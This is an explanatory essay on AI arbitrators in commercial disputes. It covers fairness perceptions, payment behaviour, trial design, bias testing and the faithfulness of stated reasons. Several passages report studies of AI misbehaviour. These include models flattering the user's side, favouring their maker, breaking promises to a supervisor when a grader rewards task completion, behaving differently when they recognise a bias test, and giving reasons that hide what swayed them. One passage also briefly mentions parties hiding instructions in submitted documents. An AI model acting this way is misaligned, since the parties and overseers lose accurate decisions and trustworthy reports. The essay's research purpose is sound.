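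Responsibility should also go to whoever could have prevented the mistake. It is fair to blame an arbitrator for missing an email in the file, but she cannot inspect the model's training or compare hundreds of other awards. If a software update made the system reject nearly every claim based on a spoken order, each reviewer might see one plausible draft and approve it. Only the AAA could notice the pattern, tell the affected parties and pay for new arbitrations.

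## Whether fairness ratings predict what losing parties do

Much of what researchers know about reactions to AI decisions comes from people who read about somebody else's loss and had nothing at stake. A contractor that has just lost $40,000 to a subcontractor may react differently. The subcontractor cares less about how the contractor rates the procedure than about whether the contractor pays without a court fight. Fairness ratings are a useful guide to payment only if people who call a procedure fair are also more likely to pay.

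### Litigants who could reject the award

Some American courts send civil cases to an arbitrator before trial. Unlike in usual arbitration, either side can reject the award and have a trial instead, so researchers can see whether people accept a result they are free to refuse.

*Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution* (Lind, Kulik and colleagues, 1993) reports two studies of individuals and companies with contract or tort cases in the federal courts (torts are civil wrongs such as negligence). Litigants who thought the procedure fair were much more likely to accept the award. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) gives the figures for courts in nine states. On a scale where zero means no association, acceptance had a link of 0.47 with perceived fairness and 0.20 with the size of the award. Companies also relied heavily on fairness, so we can't assume that a building firm looks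 only at the money.

These results are the best evidence that fairness ratings matter to people with something to lose, but a party may call a procedure unfair because it lost. Lind, Kulik and colleagues found that much or all of the influence of litigants' opinions of the award came through their fairness judgments, so the 0.20 probably understates how much the result mattered.

A litigant who rejects a nonbinding award gets a second decision at trial. If they thought the arbitrator was careful and unbiased, they may expect a judge to reach the same result, which would make a trial a waste of money. Fairness ratings would then predict acceptance even among litigants who care only about winning. A contractor in binding arbitration gets no second decision, so this reason for accepting a fair award doesn't apply.

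A New Jersey programme shows more directly that litigants act on their wish for a hearing. In the 1980s the state required non-binding arbitration for car accident claims of up to $15,000, hoping to reduce its courts' workload. MacCoun, who helped evaluate the programme, reports that cases took longer to finish. Few would have gone to trial without the programme, and private settlements fell from 92% to 45% of cases because people went to the hearing instead. Their most common reason was to tell their side of the story, which they rated above winning or saving money.

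### What litigants valued

For *Perception of Justice* (1989), Lind, MacCoun and colleagues interviewed 286 plaintiffs and defendants in fairly small injury cases: 122 in Fairfax County, Virginia, 90 in Prince George's County, Maryland, and 74 in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. Their cases had ended in a trial, non-binding arbitration, a judge-led settlement conference or a private settlement. These litigants rated trials and arbitration hearings more favourably than settlement conferences, according to RAND's summary of the report.

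The journal version, *In the Eye of the Beholder* (1990), adds that litigants thought trials and arbitration were fairer than private settlement, apparently because their case was treated with more respect at a hearing. Their fairness ratings and their satisfaction with the result had little to do with the amount paid, what the case cost or how long it took. They judged the result against what they had expected. A contractor that expected to pay $45,000 might be fairly content with having to pay $40,000, while one whose lawyer had predicted $10,000 would be furious.

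This is awkward for a service that sells speed and a lower price. The litigants liked arbitration because they found it dignified and careful, and they had little interest in informal, simplified procedures. A low price and a quick decision may still influence whether companies choose an AI arbitrator, but they seem unlikely to console the loser. However, the interviews measured opinions rather than behavior, and the litigants had injury claims, which are more personal than most disputes over invoices.

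### Accepting a decision and obeying it

Tom Tyler and Yuen Huo came closer to measuring behaviour in a 2002 study of Californians who had dealt with the police or courts. MacCoun reports how strongly three opinions predicted whether people accepted the decision, which is an attitude, and whether they complied with it.

| Opinion | Link with acceptance | Link with compliance |
|---|---|---|
| The authority was trustworthy | 0.46 | 0.12 |
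| It treated them fairly | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| The outcome was fair | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Trust and fair treatment predicted acceptance well but compliance poorly. Tyler and Huo attribute this to fear of force or punishment, which can make people comply whatever they think. In arbitration, too, a contractor that distrusts its AI arbitrator may still pay on time to avoid legal fees.

Resentment can still show up in other ways. MacCoun also describes a survey of 996 workers who had been fired or laid off, in which treatment during the dismissal predicted who filed a legal claim better than the claim's expected value did. Follow-up interviews four months later suggested that bad treatment led to the claims rather than the other way round. A contractor that felt mistreated might likewise challenge the award in court before paying it, or pay it but remove the arbitration clause from its next contract.

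Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 studies and found that fair procedure typically has a stronger effect on people's reactions when the result is bad. A winner has little reason to examine how the arbitrator behaved. Allan Lind and Kees van den Bos explain part of this by treating fairness as a mental shortcut. People who cannot tell whether an authority will exploit them judge it by how it treats them, and they rely on this less once they know whether it is trustworthy. An AI arbitrator is new to almost everyone, so on this theory its early users should pay unusually close attention to the procedure.

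A good procedure does not always make a verdict seem fair. In an experiment by Linda Skitka and David Houston, due process affected people's opinion of a verdict when the evidence was ambiguous. But when they had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent, they thought a conviction unfair however good the trial had been. The contractor's director may be just as certain that nobody ordered the extra work. MacCoun doubts that this effect is common among litigants, because most of them are convinced they are right and still respond to fair treatment.

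Tyler, Huo and Lind found in 1999 that people choosing a procedure wanted the one most likely to give them a good outcome, but once they knew the outcome, they judged the procedure by how it had treated them. Companies might therefore choose an AI arbitrator because it is cheap and accurate, and later resent it for reasons they hadn't considered when they signed.

### Experiments with real money

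Chugunova and Luhan (2024) found such a difference between choosing and judging in *Ruled by robots*. In their online experiment, two people earned tokens from a coin toss, from counting zeros in a grid and from solving a puzzle. Each 100 tokens turned out to be worth between €1 and €6. A third party then divided the earnings. Each player could ask for a human or an algorithm to do this, and if they disagreed, one player's choice was picked at random.

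More than 64% chose the algorithm, whether or not the human would learn which paintings each player preferred. That knowledge could have led to favouritism, so a fear of bias does not seem to explain the choice. Players who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were less likely to want the algorithm. Afterwards, however, people were slightly more satisfied with human decisions, even allowing for how the money was divided. Divisions that fitted no recognisable principle, such as equal shares or reward for effort, annoyed them most.

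The result contradicts the divorce experiments, in which people were much less willing to submit their case to an AI. The stakes were lower than in a divorce, since the players were dividing only a few euros, and no law or evidence was involved. But the money was real, and the result is a reason not to assume that people will refuse an AI because they give it low fairness ratings.

In *Judged by Robots*, Locci and Massoni (2025) let people who broke a rule choose who would punish them. In each round, four players received 200 points each and decided how many to put into a shared project. Every point in the project paid half a point to each of the four, so the group did best if everyone contributed everything, but each player did better by keeping their points. Anyone who contributed less than 200 lost points and could choose whether a computer or a fifth player imposed the penalty. The researchers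 paid players for one round at 3.7 cents a point.

In one version of the game, the computer and the human applied the same fixed penalties. In another, the computer picked at random between a mild penalty and a severe one, while the human chose between them. A player who had contributed 100 points would lose either 95 or 150 points, a difference of about €2. In a third, players did not know the possible penalties in advance.

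When the penalty was uncertain, players who had broken the rule badly preferred the computer, perhaps because they expected a person to be angry with them. They rated the two as similarly fair, except that players thought the mild penalty fairer when a human had chosen it than when the computer had picked it by chance. People apparently give credit for mercy only to someone who could have been harsh. An arbitrator has less room for mercy, because any leniency toward the contractor costs the subcontractor money.

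The ratings are hard to compare because each player rated the punisher they had picked, and players who disliked computers would mostly have avoided them. Neither experiment measured compliance. The organisers took the money, so players had no chance to refuse.

Asking people to predict behaviour is a poor substitute for observing it. Grolleau and colleagues asked participants to guess how other people would respond to penalties from an AI or a judge. Participants thought a penalty from an AI would do more than the same penalty from a judge to discourage dog owners from leaving waste on the road, although they rated the two as equally fair. They expected no such difference for people who set fire to dry grass, and nobody checked either prediction.

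Comparable figures from real automated decisions are hard to find. Online marketplaces use software to settle many refund disputes, but they often control the payment, so the losing side cannot choose whether to comply. Even ordinary courts may not know who pays. The four Boston-area courts in Wissler's (1995) *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court* kept no record of payments, so Wissler had to telephone litigants 6 to 12 weeks after their court date to ask how much of the money had arrived.

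### MacCoun's warning

Fair procedure can make losers more willing to accept a result. MacCoun calls this a double-edged sword, because an authority can offer the appearance of fairness as an easy substitute for fair results. He borrows an idea from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who wrote in 1952 about how confidence tricksters "cool the mark out", which means helping the victim to accept his loss and go home quietly.

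MacCoun describes a settlement conference that a colleague sat in on. The lawyers agreed on terms without their clients present, but the plaintiff's lawyer feared that his or her client would refuse because she wanted her day in court. So the judge dressed for a trial, took the plaintiff to an empty courtroom and let her give her account from the witness stand. She then agreed to the settlement. An insurance executive also once asked MacCoun how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest the company's decisions.

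The warning is harder to dismiss given the 1990 experiment in which people valued speaking even after a decision was final. Lind and his co-authors told participants that their comments could not change anything. They noted that a chance to speak would be even more likely to raise fairness ratings if a decision-maker hid that it was ignoring people.

An AI arbitrator would make this kind of manipulation easier. A judge can impress only one plaintiff at a time, but software can give every party a patient, respectful reply and test thousands of wordings to see which gets the best ratings. The provider sees ratings and payments within weeks but may never learn which awards were wrong, so it will naturally optimize for ratings and payments, even if nobody intends to deceive the parties.

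Suppose an AI arbitrator orders payment in 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. An update that gives its awards a warmer style raises voluntary payment from 90% to 95%, whether or not the award is right. Another 45 winners who deserved their money receive it without going to court, and 5 more losers pay money they do not owe. If the update had also doubled the number of wrong awards to 200, the payment rate would still have risen to 95%, and the provider would have counted the update as a success. Perceived legitimacy is therefore a poor target for designers, because it can rise while warranted legitimacy falls.

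There are good replies to the warning. MacCoun himself notes that it is arrogant for scholars to tell ordinary people that they misunderstand their own situation. Most disputes have a loser, who is better off accepting a correct result and moving on than fighting it for another year. Psychologists often regard this kind of adjustment as healthy. The worry about false contentment also first arose about employers and governments, which gain when people stop complaining. An arbitrator deciding between two similar companies has less to gain from pacifying either one, though its provider would still like fewer complaints.

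These replies defend acceptance of sound decisions, and the warning is about unsound ones. Both sides could therefore agree that a better measure is whether losing parties accept correct awards more readily than incorrect ones. They should if an AI arbitrator's reasons and procedure help them recognize a good decision. If they pay both kinds of award at equally high rates, the procedure is only calming them down.

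### A trial with real cases

An arbitral institution could settle much of this with an experiment. It would invite parties willing to accept either a human or an AI arbitrator, and assign each case to one or the other at random. It would record whether the loser paid in full before the winner took any step to enforce the award, whether the loser challenged the award in court, and whether each party chose the same kind of arbitrator for its next dispute.

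Random assignment matters because parties who choose their own procedure differ in other ways. Wissler describes this problem in research on mediation. Defendants who admitted owing part of the money were more likely both to settle through a mediator and to pay, so mediation could look better at producing payment than it was. Similarly, companies that volunteer for an AI arbitrator might be unusually organised and pay all their bills on time. Researchers have already studied real disputants whose procedure was assigned. *Comparing Three Processes Underlying Judgments of Procedural Justice* followed 158 coal miners whose grievances went to either mediation or arbitration.

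The trial would need many cases. Suppose 90% of losers pay voluntarily after a human's award, and the institution wants to know whether this falls to 85% with an AI. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The standard formula gives the number of awards needed in each group:

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.875 × 0.125) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15))² ÷ (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 686

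Here 0.875 is the average of the two payment rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.842 to the 80% chance. The two groups together need 1,372 awards that order someone to pay. Cases that settle, or in which the claimant gets nothing, would not count toward this total. At 50 suitable awards a month, the trial would take more than two years, and the AAA's system had produced no awards by March 2026. A pilot with 100 awards in each group would be much quicker, but could reliably detect only a fall from 90% to about 75%.

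Earlier research suggests that a drop of five points is a reasonable size to look for. The fairness gap in the bail experiment was about a third of a standard deviation, and a 90% payment rate has a standard deviation of 0.3. If fairness influenced payment as strongly as it predicted acceptance of non-binding awards, payment would fall by 0.33 × 0.47 × 0.3, or just under five percentage points. Tyler and Huo's figures for compliance suggest a smaller effect. Even if trust fell by as much as perceived fairness, payment would fall by 0.33 × (0.12 + 0.06) × 0.3, or just under two points. Detecting a two-point fall would take about 3,840 awards in each group. Both estimates treat correlations as causes, so the real effect could well be smaller.

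Finding no difference would also be useful. If 90% of losers paid in both groups of 686, the institution could be fairly confident that the true rates were within about three percentage points of each other. Nearly everyone might pay eventually to avoid a court judgment, so the number of days until payment would reveal reluctance that a yes-or-no measure would miss. Tracking payments through an account at the institution would be more reliable than telephoning people, since only 16–36% of the litigants in Wissler's trial-only group completed an interview.

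To answer MacCoun's warning, experienced arbitrators would check a sample of awards against the case files without knowing whether a human or an AI had written each one. The institution could then compare payment of sound and unsound awards within each group. This would also help show whether any fall in payment came from losers rejecting the AI or from worse decisions.

The trial would provide little evidence about parties who refused to take part. If the institution invited 5,000 pairs of companies and in 4,000 of them at least one company insisted on a human, even identical payment rates among the other 1,000 would not show that most parties would accept an AI arbitrator. The institution should publish the number of refusals with the results and record whether the party that refused was usually the one expecting to lose.

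## Equal treatment of the parties and independence from the maker

An AI arbitrator has to be even-handed and independent to deserve the parties' acceptance. Fairness ratings and payment records measure only how parties respond to it. The arbitrator is even-handed if swapping details that should not matter, such as the parties' names, order of appearance or writing styles, does not change its verdict. It is independent if it does not serve the interests of any party, the institution that provides it or the company that developed the model.

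An AI arbitrator can be independent of its maker without treating the parties equally, or the reverse. It might have no tie to anyone and still favour whichever party it reads about first. Or it might treat every contractor and subcontractor alike until its own developer is a party. That could happen in construction disputes, because OpenAI supplies the models behind the AAA's system and, like other AI companies, needs data centres built.

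Neither property guarantees a correct verdict. An arbitrator that rejected every claim would pass any test that only exchanged the parties' names.

### Whether order or chance decides the winner

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested whether the order in which parties are presented affects how language models decide real legal disputes. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had disagreed, and had language models write arguments for both sides. The cases were then decided by 20 models, some of them the same model with different settings. When they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials.

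Some of those changes would have happened anyway, because models vary from run to run. Suttle and Lillis measured how often each model gave its usual answer when given the facts without any arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 97% of the time. If that rate held in every case, two identical runs would disagree 2 × 0.97 × 0.03 = 5.8% of the time. If all the variation came from a few cases in which the model was equally likely to give either answer, they would disagree 3% of the time. The same calculations give a range for each of the other models.

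| Model | Winner changed after reversal | Change expected from chance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 8–15% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 7–13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 3–6% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (reasoning) | 24% | 12–21% |
| GPT-5-nano (minimal reasoning) | 58% | 28–40% |

Order clearly mattered for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but chance could explain the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5-nano changed the winner more than half the time, which is worse than a coin toss. These ranges are rough, since a model may be more or less consistent when it has arguments to weigh.

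Most of the larger models did not consistently favour the first-named or the second-named party, but Mistral Small 3.2 picked the first-named party only 35% of the time. The claimant is usually named first in arbitration, so this lean would work against subcontractors seeking payment.

Random variation in an AI's rulings is a separate problem. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three models 500 questions from American appeals on which the judges had split, 20 times each. Claude 3.5 changed its choice of winner at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert reviewed pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them; the models had weighed the arguments differently. Two human arbitrators might do the same in a hard case, but a contractor ordered to pay $40,000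 could reasonably object if a second run of the same software would have ruled in its favor.

Newer models give more consistent verdicts, at least on general questions. Much of the evidence comes from a task called "LLM-as-a-judge", in which a language model picks the better of two answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five models from 2026. On everyday user questions, sending the same prompt twice changed between 2% and 9% of verdicts. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the prompt did, compared with 37 and 21 more for two models from 2024. Some recent models do less well. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places.

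An AI's judgment can also depend on how the question is put. In *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 70B scored answers individually and also compared them in pairs. Counting ties, the scores and the comparisons conflicted in 23% of pairs. An AI arbitrator that rated each side's account separately might therefore reach a different result from one that compared the accounts directly.

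People are also influenced by which side speaks first. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human debate judges picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. A party that rejects an AI arbitrator because of order effects may encounter them with a human arbitrator too.

### A swap test on the $40,000 claim

An institution could test its own system similarly. Suppose it writes 200 variants of the subcontractor's claim that differ in how clear the emails are, when notice was given, and how detailed the invoices are. It runs each variant twice, once with the subcontractor first and once with the contractor first. Swapping the order changes the winner in 14 of the 200 cases, or 7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 11%.

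In 11 of those 14 cases, whichever company is named first wins, and in the other 3, whichever is named second wins. If the changes had no consistent direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time (a two-sided p-value of about 0.06). This is suggestive but not strong evidence that the system favours the first-named party. A test of 400 cases with the same proportions would give a split of 22 to 6 and a p-value of about 0.004.

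Even if the lean toward the first-named party is real, it is small. That party wins once in each of the 186 stable cases and twice in each of the 11, for a total of 208 wins in 400 runs, or 52%. Claimants would win 4 percentage points more often if they were always named first than if they were always named second.

The result leaves several things open:

- The changes may come from chance. The institution also needs to run each case twice in the same order, and if 13 of 200 winners change then, order adds almost nothing.
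- The average may hide a problem in close cases. If 150 of the variants were easy and all 14 changes came from the other 50, the rate among close cases would be 28%.
- The system may favour contractors in both orders. To detect that, the institution would need mirrored cases, in which a contractor claims $40,000 from a subcontractor on equally strong evidence.

Close cases probably matter most, because parties tend to settle the clear ones. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight models that return a probability for each answer instead of writing text. In most of the tests, irrelevant changes flipped 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 60%, but only 3% of those above 90%.

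The institution could also run every live dispute twice, once with the parties' names in each order. If the winner changed, the human arbitrator would decide without seeing a draft. At the rate in this example, that would happen in 7 of every 100 cases. The parties in those cases would save less time and money, but the order of their names would no longer determine which draft the arbitrator saw.

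### Names and personal traits

Studies of how models treat different groups have produced conflicting results. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) created 177,100 versions of 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments by changing one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, or whether the court broadcast the trial. At the setting that minimises randomness, 14 of 15 models showed statistically significant differences in sentencing more often than chance would explain. Their biases tended to match those already found in real courts. For example, when a defendant's sex affected a model's sentences, women generally got shorter ones.

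These were mostly small or mid-sized models, and on average they missed the real sentence by more than five years. The number of significant differences also doesn't show how large each one was.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models on job applications, loan files and emergency patients, changing only the person's name. After correction for multiple testing, none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference. In hiring, they could rule out even a small penalty in how the models ranked candidates, but in lending and medicine they could have missed a small one. A candidate's place in the list mattered about as much as the largest demographic difference.

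Better models may explain part of the difference, but a name is also a weaker signal than an explicit statement about someone's sex or wealth. Neither study covers contract disputes, where a company's name might suggest that its owners are immigrants or that it is a large national firm.

An average can also hide effects that cancel out. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three current models to rate the writing in four of his own documents, changing only the name in the filename. On average, Gemini 4 Argon rated documents "from Chen" only 0.05 points lower on a ten-point scale than the same ones "from Sergey", but it rated one document 0.24 points higher under the name Chen and another 0.35 points lower. A test of an arbitrator should count every verdict that changes with the name, because a subcontractor who loses because of a name is not compensated by another's win.

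How a party comes across may also affect how an AI treats them. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that prestige swayed five models less than it sways people. But the models showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect than people do, which is the tendency to think better of someone because they have been wronged.

### Writing style and whose story it is

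Parties increasingly write with AI, and models seem to favour AI-written text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between human and AI descriptions of the same product. The models chose GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The reanalysis found no clear sign that models favoured their own writing over another model's. If the same preference affected legal submissions, a party that wrote without AI would be at a disadvantage whichever of these models the institution used.

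However, choosing a product description is largely a matter of style, while an arbitrator can rely on contracts and emails. The models in that experiment are also old. Some related evidence comes from legal work, where the AI grader in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* gave AI-written exam answers very high marks for logic and use of legal provisions, and largely overlooked the weaknesses that human examiners found.

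Lukassen and colleagues found that the way an answer is presented still influences current models. All five of the 2026 models they tested were less likely to choose the better answer when it contained padding, and an emotional tone swayed them about as much as it had swayed the older models. They caution that the emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear. Even so, a subcontractor who writes a long, angry statement without a lawyer may risk losing for reasons unrelated to the evidence in the site log.

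AI could also reduce this disadvantage, since the subcontractor can use it to write a clearer statement for almost nothing. The institution can help by rewriting both sides' arguments in the same plain style before the system analyses them. Żatuchin cites research in which rewriting two answers in one style reduced models' preference for their own text by a third to a half. The AAA's summaries might have a similar effect, as long as they omit nothing important.

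Models can also favor whichever party is the user. For *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 60 disputes, including one between roommates about cleaning, with a full account from each side. The model always saw both accounts, and only their order and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed. GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B both tended to side with the user. GPT-4.1's average shift toward the user was large enough to turn a 1% chance of supporting a side into a 99% chance, although it leaned against the user in a minority of disputes.

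Telling the models to ignore who the user was did not solve the problem, and telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic biased it against the user. A better method was to ask a fresh copy of the model the same question with neutral labels such as "Person D", then show its answer to the original. Even then, GPT-4.1 overrode the fresh copy's answer about a fifth of the time.

Removing irrelevant information is therefore safer than asking a model to disregard it. An AI arbitrator could analyse the dispute as one between Party A and Party B, with names restored only where they matter, such as when checking who signed the contract. Submissions could also be rewritten in the third person, since *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with mistaken opinions more often after "I believe" than after "they believe". The risk is greatest in the AAA's Resolution Simulator, where the user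 is one of the parties. If the simulator favoured its user and both companies used it, both could come away expecting to win.

A party might also hide instructions to the software in its documents. The institution can screen for these, design the system to treat everything in a submission as evidence, never as a command, and give the other side the exact text the software reads. That last step fits the existing rule that each party must receive whatever the other sends to the arbitrator.

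### Whether a model favours its maker

*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compared how favourably models answered questions about controversies involving their own makers and other companies. Some models played down their own maker's controversies. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models estimated the probability that language models would lead to human-level AI. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave the same probability whether or not the question mentioned OpenAI, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a slightly lower one when the question mentioned Google.

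Popov also found no consistent favoritism when he put the names of AI models in filenames. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated one document 0.75 points higher when the filename credited Claude instead of a rival, and another 0.56 points lower. In a follow-up experiment on texts written by AI, he did find some preference for a model's own work.

A provider's instructions may also create loyalties in a model. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models came to prefer a fictional company after being told that they were a fictional system it had trained. An institution should therefore check its own instructions for statements about who made the model and whom it works for.

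None of these experiments involved a legal dispute, and the results are too mixed to predict what would happen in one. But a human arbitrator must disclose her shares in a company even if nobody has proved that they would change her decision. The same caution suggests that a model should not decide a case involving its developer or one of the developer's close competitors. The institution could easily use another company's model or a human instead.

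### How partiality can enter without anyone intending it

In everyday cases, a developer's loyalties are probably a smaller risk than the way the institution trains and selects its system. The AAA's system learned from the association's own past awards, so if those awards slightly favoured large contractors, the system could favour them too. Testing it against past awards would not reveal this bias, because the biased answer would count as correct. Hu and colleagues found that the models that came closest to real court sentences also tended to show more bias.

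The provider's need for repeat customers could have a similar effect. Suppose it tests two equally accurate versions of its software, one of which gives contractors the benefit of the doubt in close cases. Contractors with many disputes renew more often after using that version, so the provider keeps it. Nobody has told the software to favour contractors, and the provider may not know why its customers are happier. The provider could avoid this by choosing between versions without looking at renewals, and by checking whether companies that frequently use the service win more than they should on the evidence.

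A third source of partiality is training that rewards a model for pleasing whoever evaluates it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the program grading its work rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

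A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model had therefore become more sensitive to what the grader rewarded as training went on.

An arbitration model might likewise learn to write awards that its evaluators like. This problem is hard to notice because those would usually also be the awards the contract requires. But if the evaluators tended to approve of awards that split the difference, a subcontractor with a strong claim to $40,000 might keep getting $25,000.

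This possibility also makes tests less trustworthy, because a model might behave better when it recognises one. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what they thought a request was for. The models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time when the applications were identical except for the names, but only 2% of the time when the applications also differed in quality. A swap test should therefore look like ordinary work, with cases that vary in many ways at once.

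### The same mistake in every case

A human arbitrator's bias affects only her own cases, and parties who hear about it can choose someone else. An AI arbitrator can repeat a mistake in every case it decides. Suppose a contractor has 200 disputes that all depend on one clause in its standard form. If 200 human arbitrators each have an independent 10% chance of misreading the clause, about 20 decisions will be wrong, usually between 12 and 28. If a single system has a 10% chance of misreading it, the average is also 20, but probably either none of the decisions will be wrong or all 200 will be.

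Adding more models may not help much. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that the votes in a panel of AI judges were not independent, so a majority vote was less reliable than it would have been with independent judges. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, each pair of models agreed on 70% to 79% of answers, while the individual models agreed with the court on only 46% to 54%. The models may have learned from similar texts, or the summaries of the cases may have biased them all in the same direction. Agreement among three models is therefore less reassuring than agreement among three arbitrators who decided separately.

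A shared mistake is, however, easier to find and fix. One update can correct it in every future AI case, whereas nobody can correct a habit in hundreds of human arbitrators at once. Awards already made are harder to repair, because the deadline for challenging them may have passed before anyone notices the pattern.

### Disclosure and challenge for a model

A model cannot search its provider's accounts for ties to the parties, so the institution would have to make the disclosures that a human arbitrator makes. Before the case begins, the institution should name the model and its developer, and state how many cases each party has brought to the institution and how much that party has paid it in fees. It should also disclose any business between the parties and the developer.

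The institution should also keep the model, its instructions and the surrounding software unchanged until the award. Popov found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the same unlabelled document an average score of 3.56 out of 10 through one service, 5.57 through another set-up and 4.77 as an uploaded file. A test of the model alone might therefore be a poor guide to how the finished product behaves. If the institution discovered a serious fault during a case, it could tell both sides and let either one ask to start again with a corrected version.

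For each version of an AI arbitrator, the institution could publish the results of swap tests on order, names and style, separately for different kinds of dispute. Parties would then know more about its leanings than they can learn about those of a human arbitrator, who discloses her ties but not her leanings and is not tested on 200 cases with the names exchanged. An outside tester should write new cases for each round, because a provider that knew the cases could tune its system to pass.

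Both sides should also be able to inspect the system on equal terms. If the contractor could run its own file through the software 50 times, it might look for the wording that wins rather than for bias. A neutral tester could prevent this by running a few tests that each side requests and sending all the results to both. For example, the subcontractor might ask the tester to swap the company names, and the contractor might ask for both statements to be rewritten in the same style.

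A party could then challenge the system over a tie, an unannounced version change or a failed test. A failed test can be stronger evidence than a tie. Owning shares only gives an arbitrator a reason to be partial, but if a verdict keeps changing when the company names change, over enough runs to rule out chance, then the names influenced it.

Someone outside the institution should decide challenges to an AI arbitrator. Under the Model Law, arbitrators rule first on challenges to themselves, but that would make little sense for a model, since Christian and Mazor found that models could not reliably work out how they would have answered without biasing information. The institution would have a strong financial reason to reject a challenge, because a successful one would cast doubt on every award that the same version had produced, whereas a successful challenge to a human arbitrator removes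 one person from one case.

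## Truthful reasons, response to argument and known limits

An AI arbitrator could treat both companies alike, have no tie to either and still deserve little trust. Its award might give reasons that had nothing to do with how it reached the verdict. It might side with whichever company argued more cleverly, or decide a case without enough evidence. Three further properties would guard against these failures:

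- Faithful reasons: the reasons in the award are the ones that produced the decision. The view that open reasoning earns acceptance depends on this, because otherwise the contractor is checking an explanation that explains nothing.
- Response to argument: relevant evidence and arguments can change the verdict, but pressure and polish can't. The view that being heard earns acceptance needs both halves, since a party whose evidence can't affect the result has not been heard, and neither has one who loses to a better writer.
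- Known limits: the system recognizes cases that a human should decide. The view that someone must answer for the award needs this, because an arbitrator can hardly take responsibility for a difficult case if nothing tells her that it is difficult.

### Testing whether reasons are faithful

Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing something in the input and checking whether the model's stated reasoning mentions its influence. In one common test, they ask a model the same question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. Suppose the hint switches the model's answer to B on 40 of 100 questions, and the model's reasoning mentions the hint on 10 of those 40. The reasoning is then faithful about the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint changed the answer.

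Real results have been about that low. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a 2025 study by Anthropic found rates as low as 25% for some kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a rate of 39% for the model DeepSeek-R1 and reports much higher figures for a newer group of models, with 69.7% of their reasoning rated faithful by one grading method and 82.6% by another. On hints about the user's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. The questions and hints also differed from Anthropic's, so it is hard to tell how much models have improved.

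Many models write working notes before they answer. *Lie to Me* found that the notes often mentioned a hint that the answer left out. In arbitration, the award is the answer, so a tester who reads only awards could miss influences that appear in the notes. An arbitral institution should keep the notes and let an outside tester read them.

The institution could run a similar test on the $40,000 claim by adding a line to the site log about a fine the contractor once paid for unsafe scaffolding on another project. If the verdict changes but the award discusses only the email of 3 March, the reasons are not faithful.

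Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested models' legal reasons by changing the law and keeping the facts the same. For example, they asked whether a state had violated a prisoner's right to private life, then whether it had violated the ban on torture on the same facts. They used seven downloadable models and about 30 cases per test. The models named the correct legal authority in 67% to 100% of their answers. The verdict changed with the authority less often, in 30% to 77% of cases in tests based on human rights and US Supreme Court decisions, and in 43% to 50% of cases about confidentiality agreements.

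These numbers don't measure unfaithfulness directly. The same facts can show a violation of both rights or of neither, and then the verdict should stay the same. Some of the changes were also noise, since just rewording the question changed 14% to 23% of verdicts in one of the human rights tests. Still, the study shows that a correct citation is weak evidence that the cited rule affected the result.

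*RFEval* (2026) instead inserts a mistake into the AI's reasoning, such as applying a criminal standard of proof to a civil claim. Suppose a draft award is altered to require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the AI continues from there. It could correct the mistake, or follow it and reject a claim that rests on one ambiguous email. If it does neither and awards the $40,000 anyway, the sentence about the standard of proof played no part in the decision.

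### Whether sound reasons need to be the real ones

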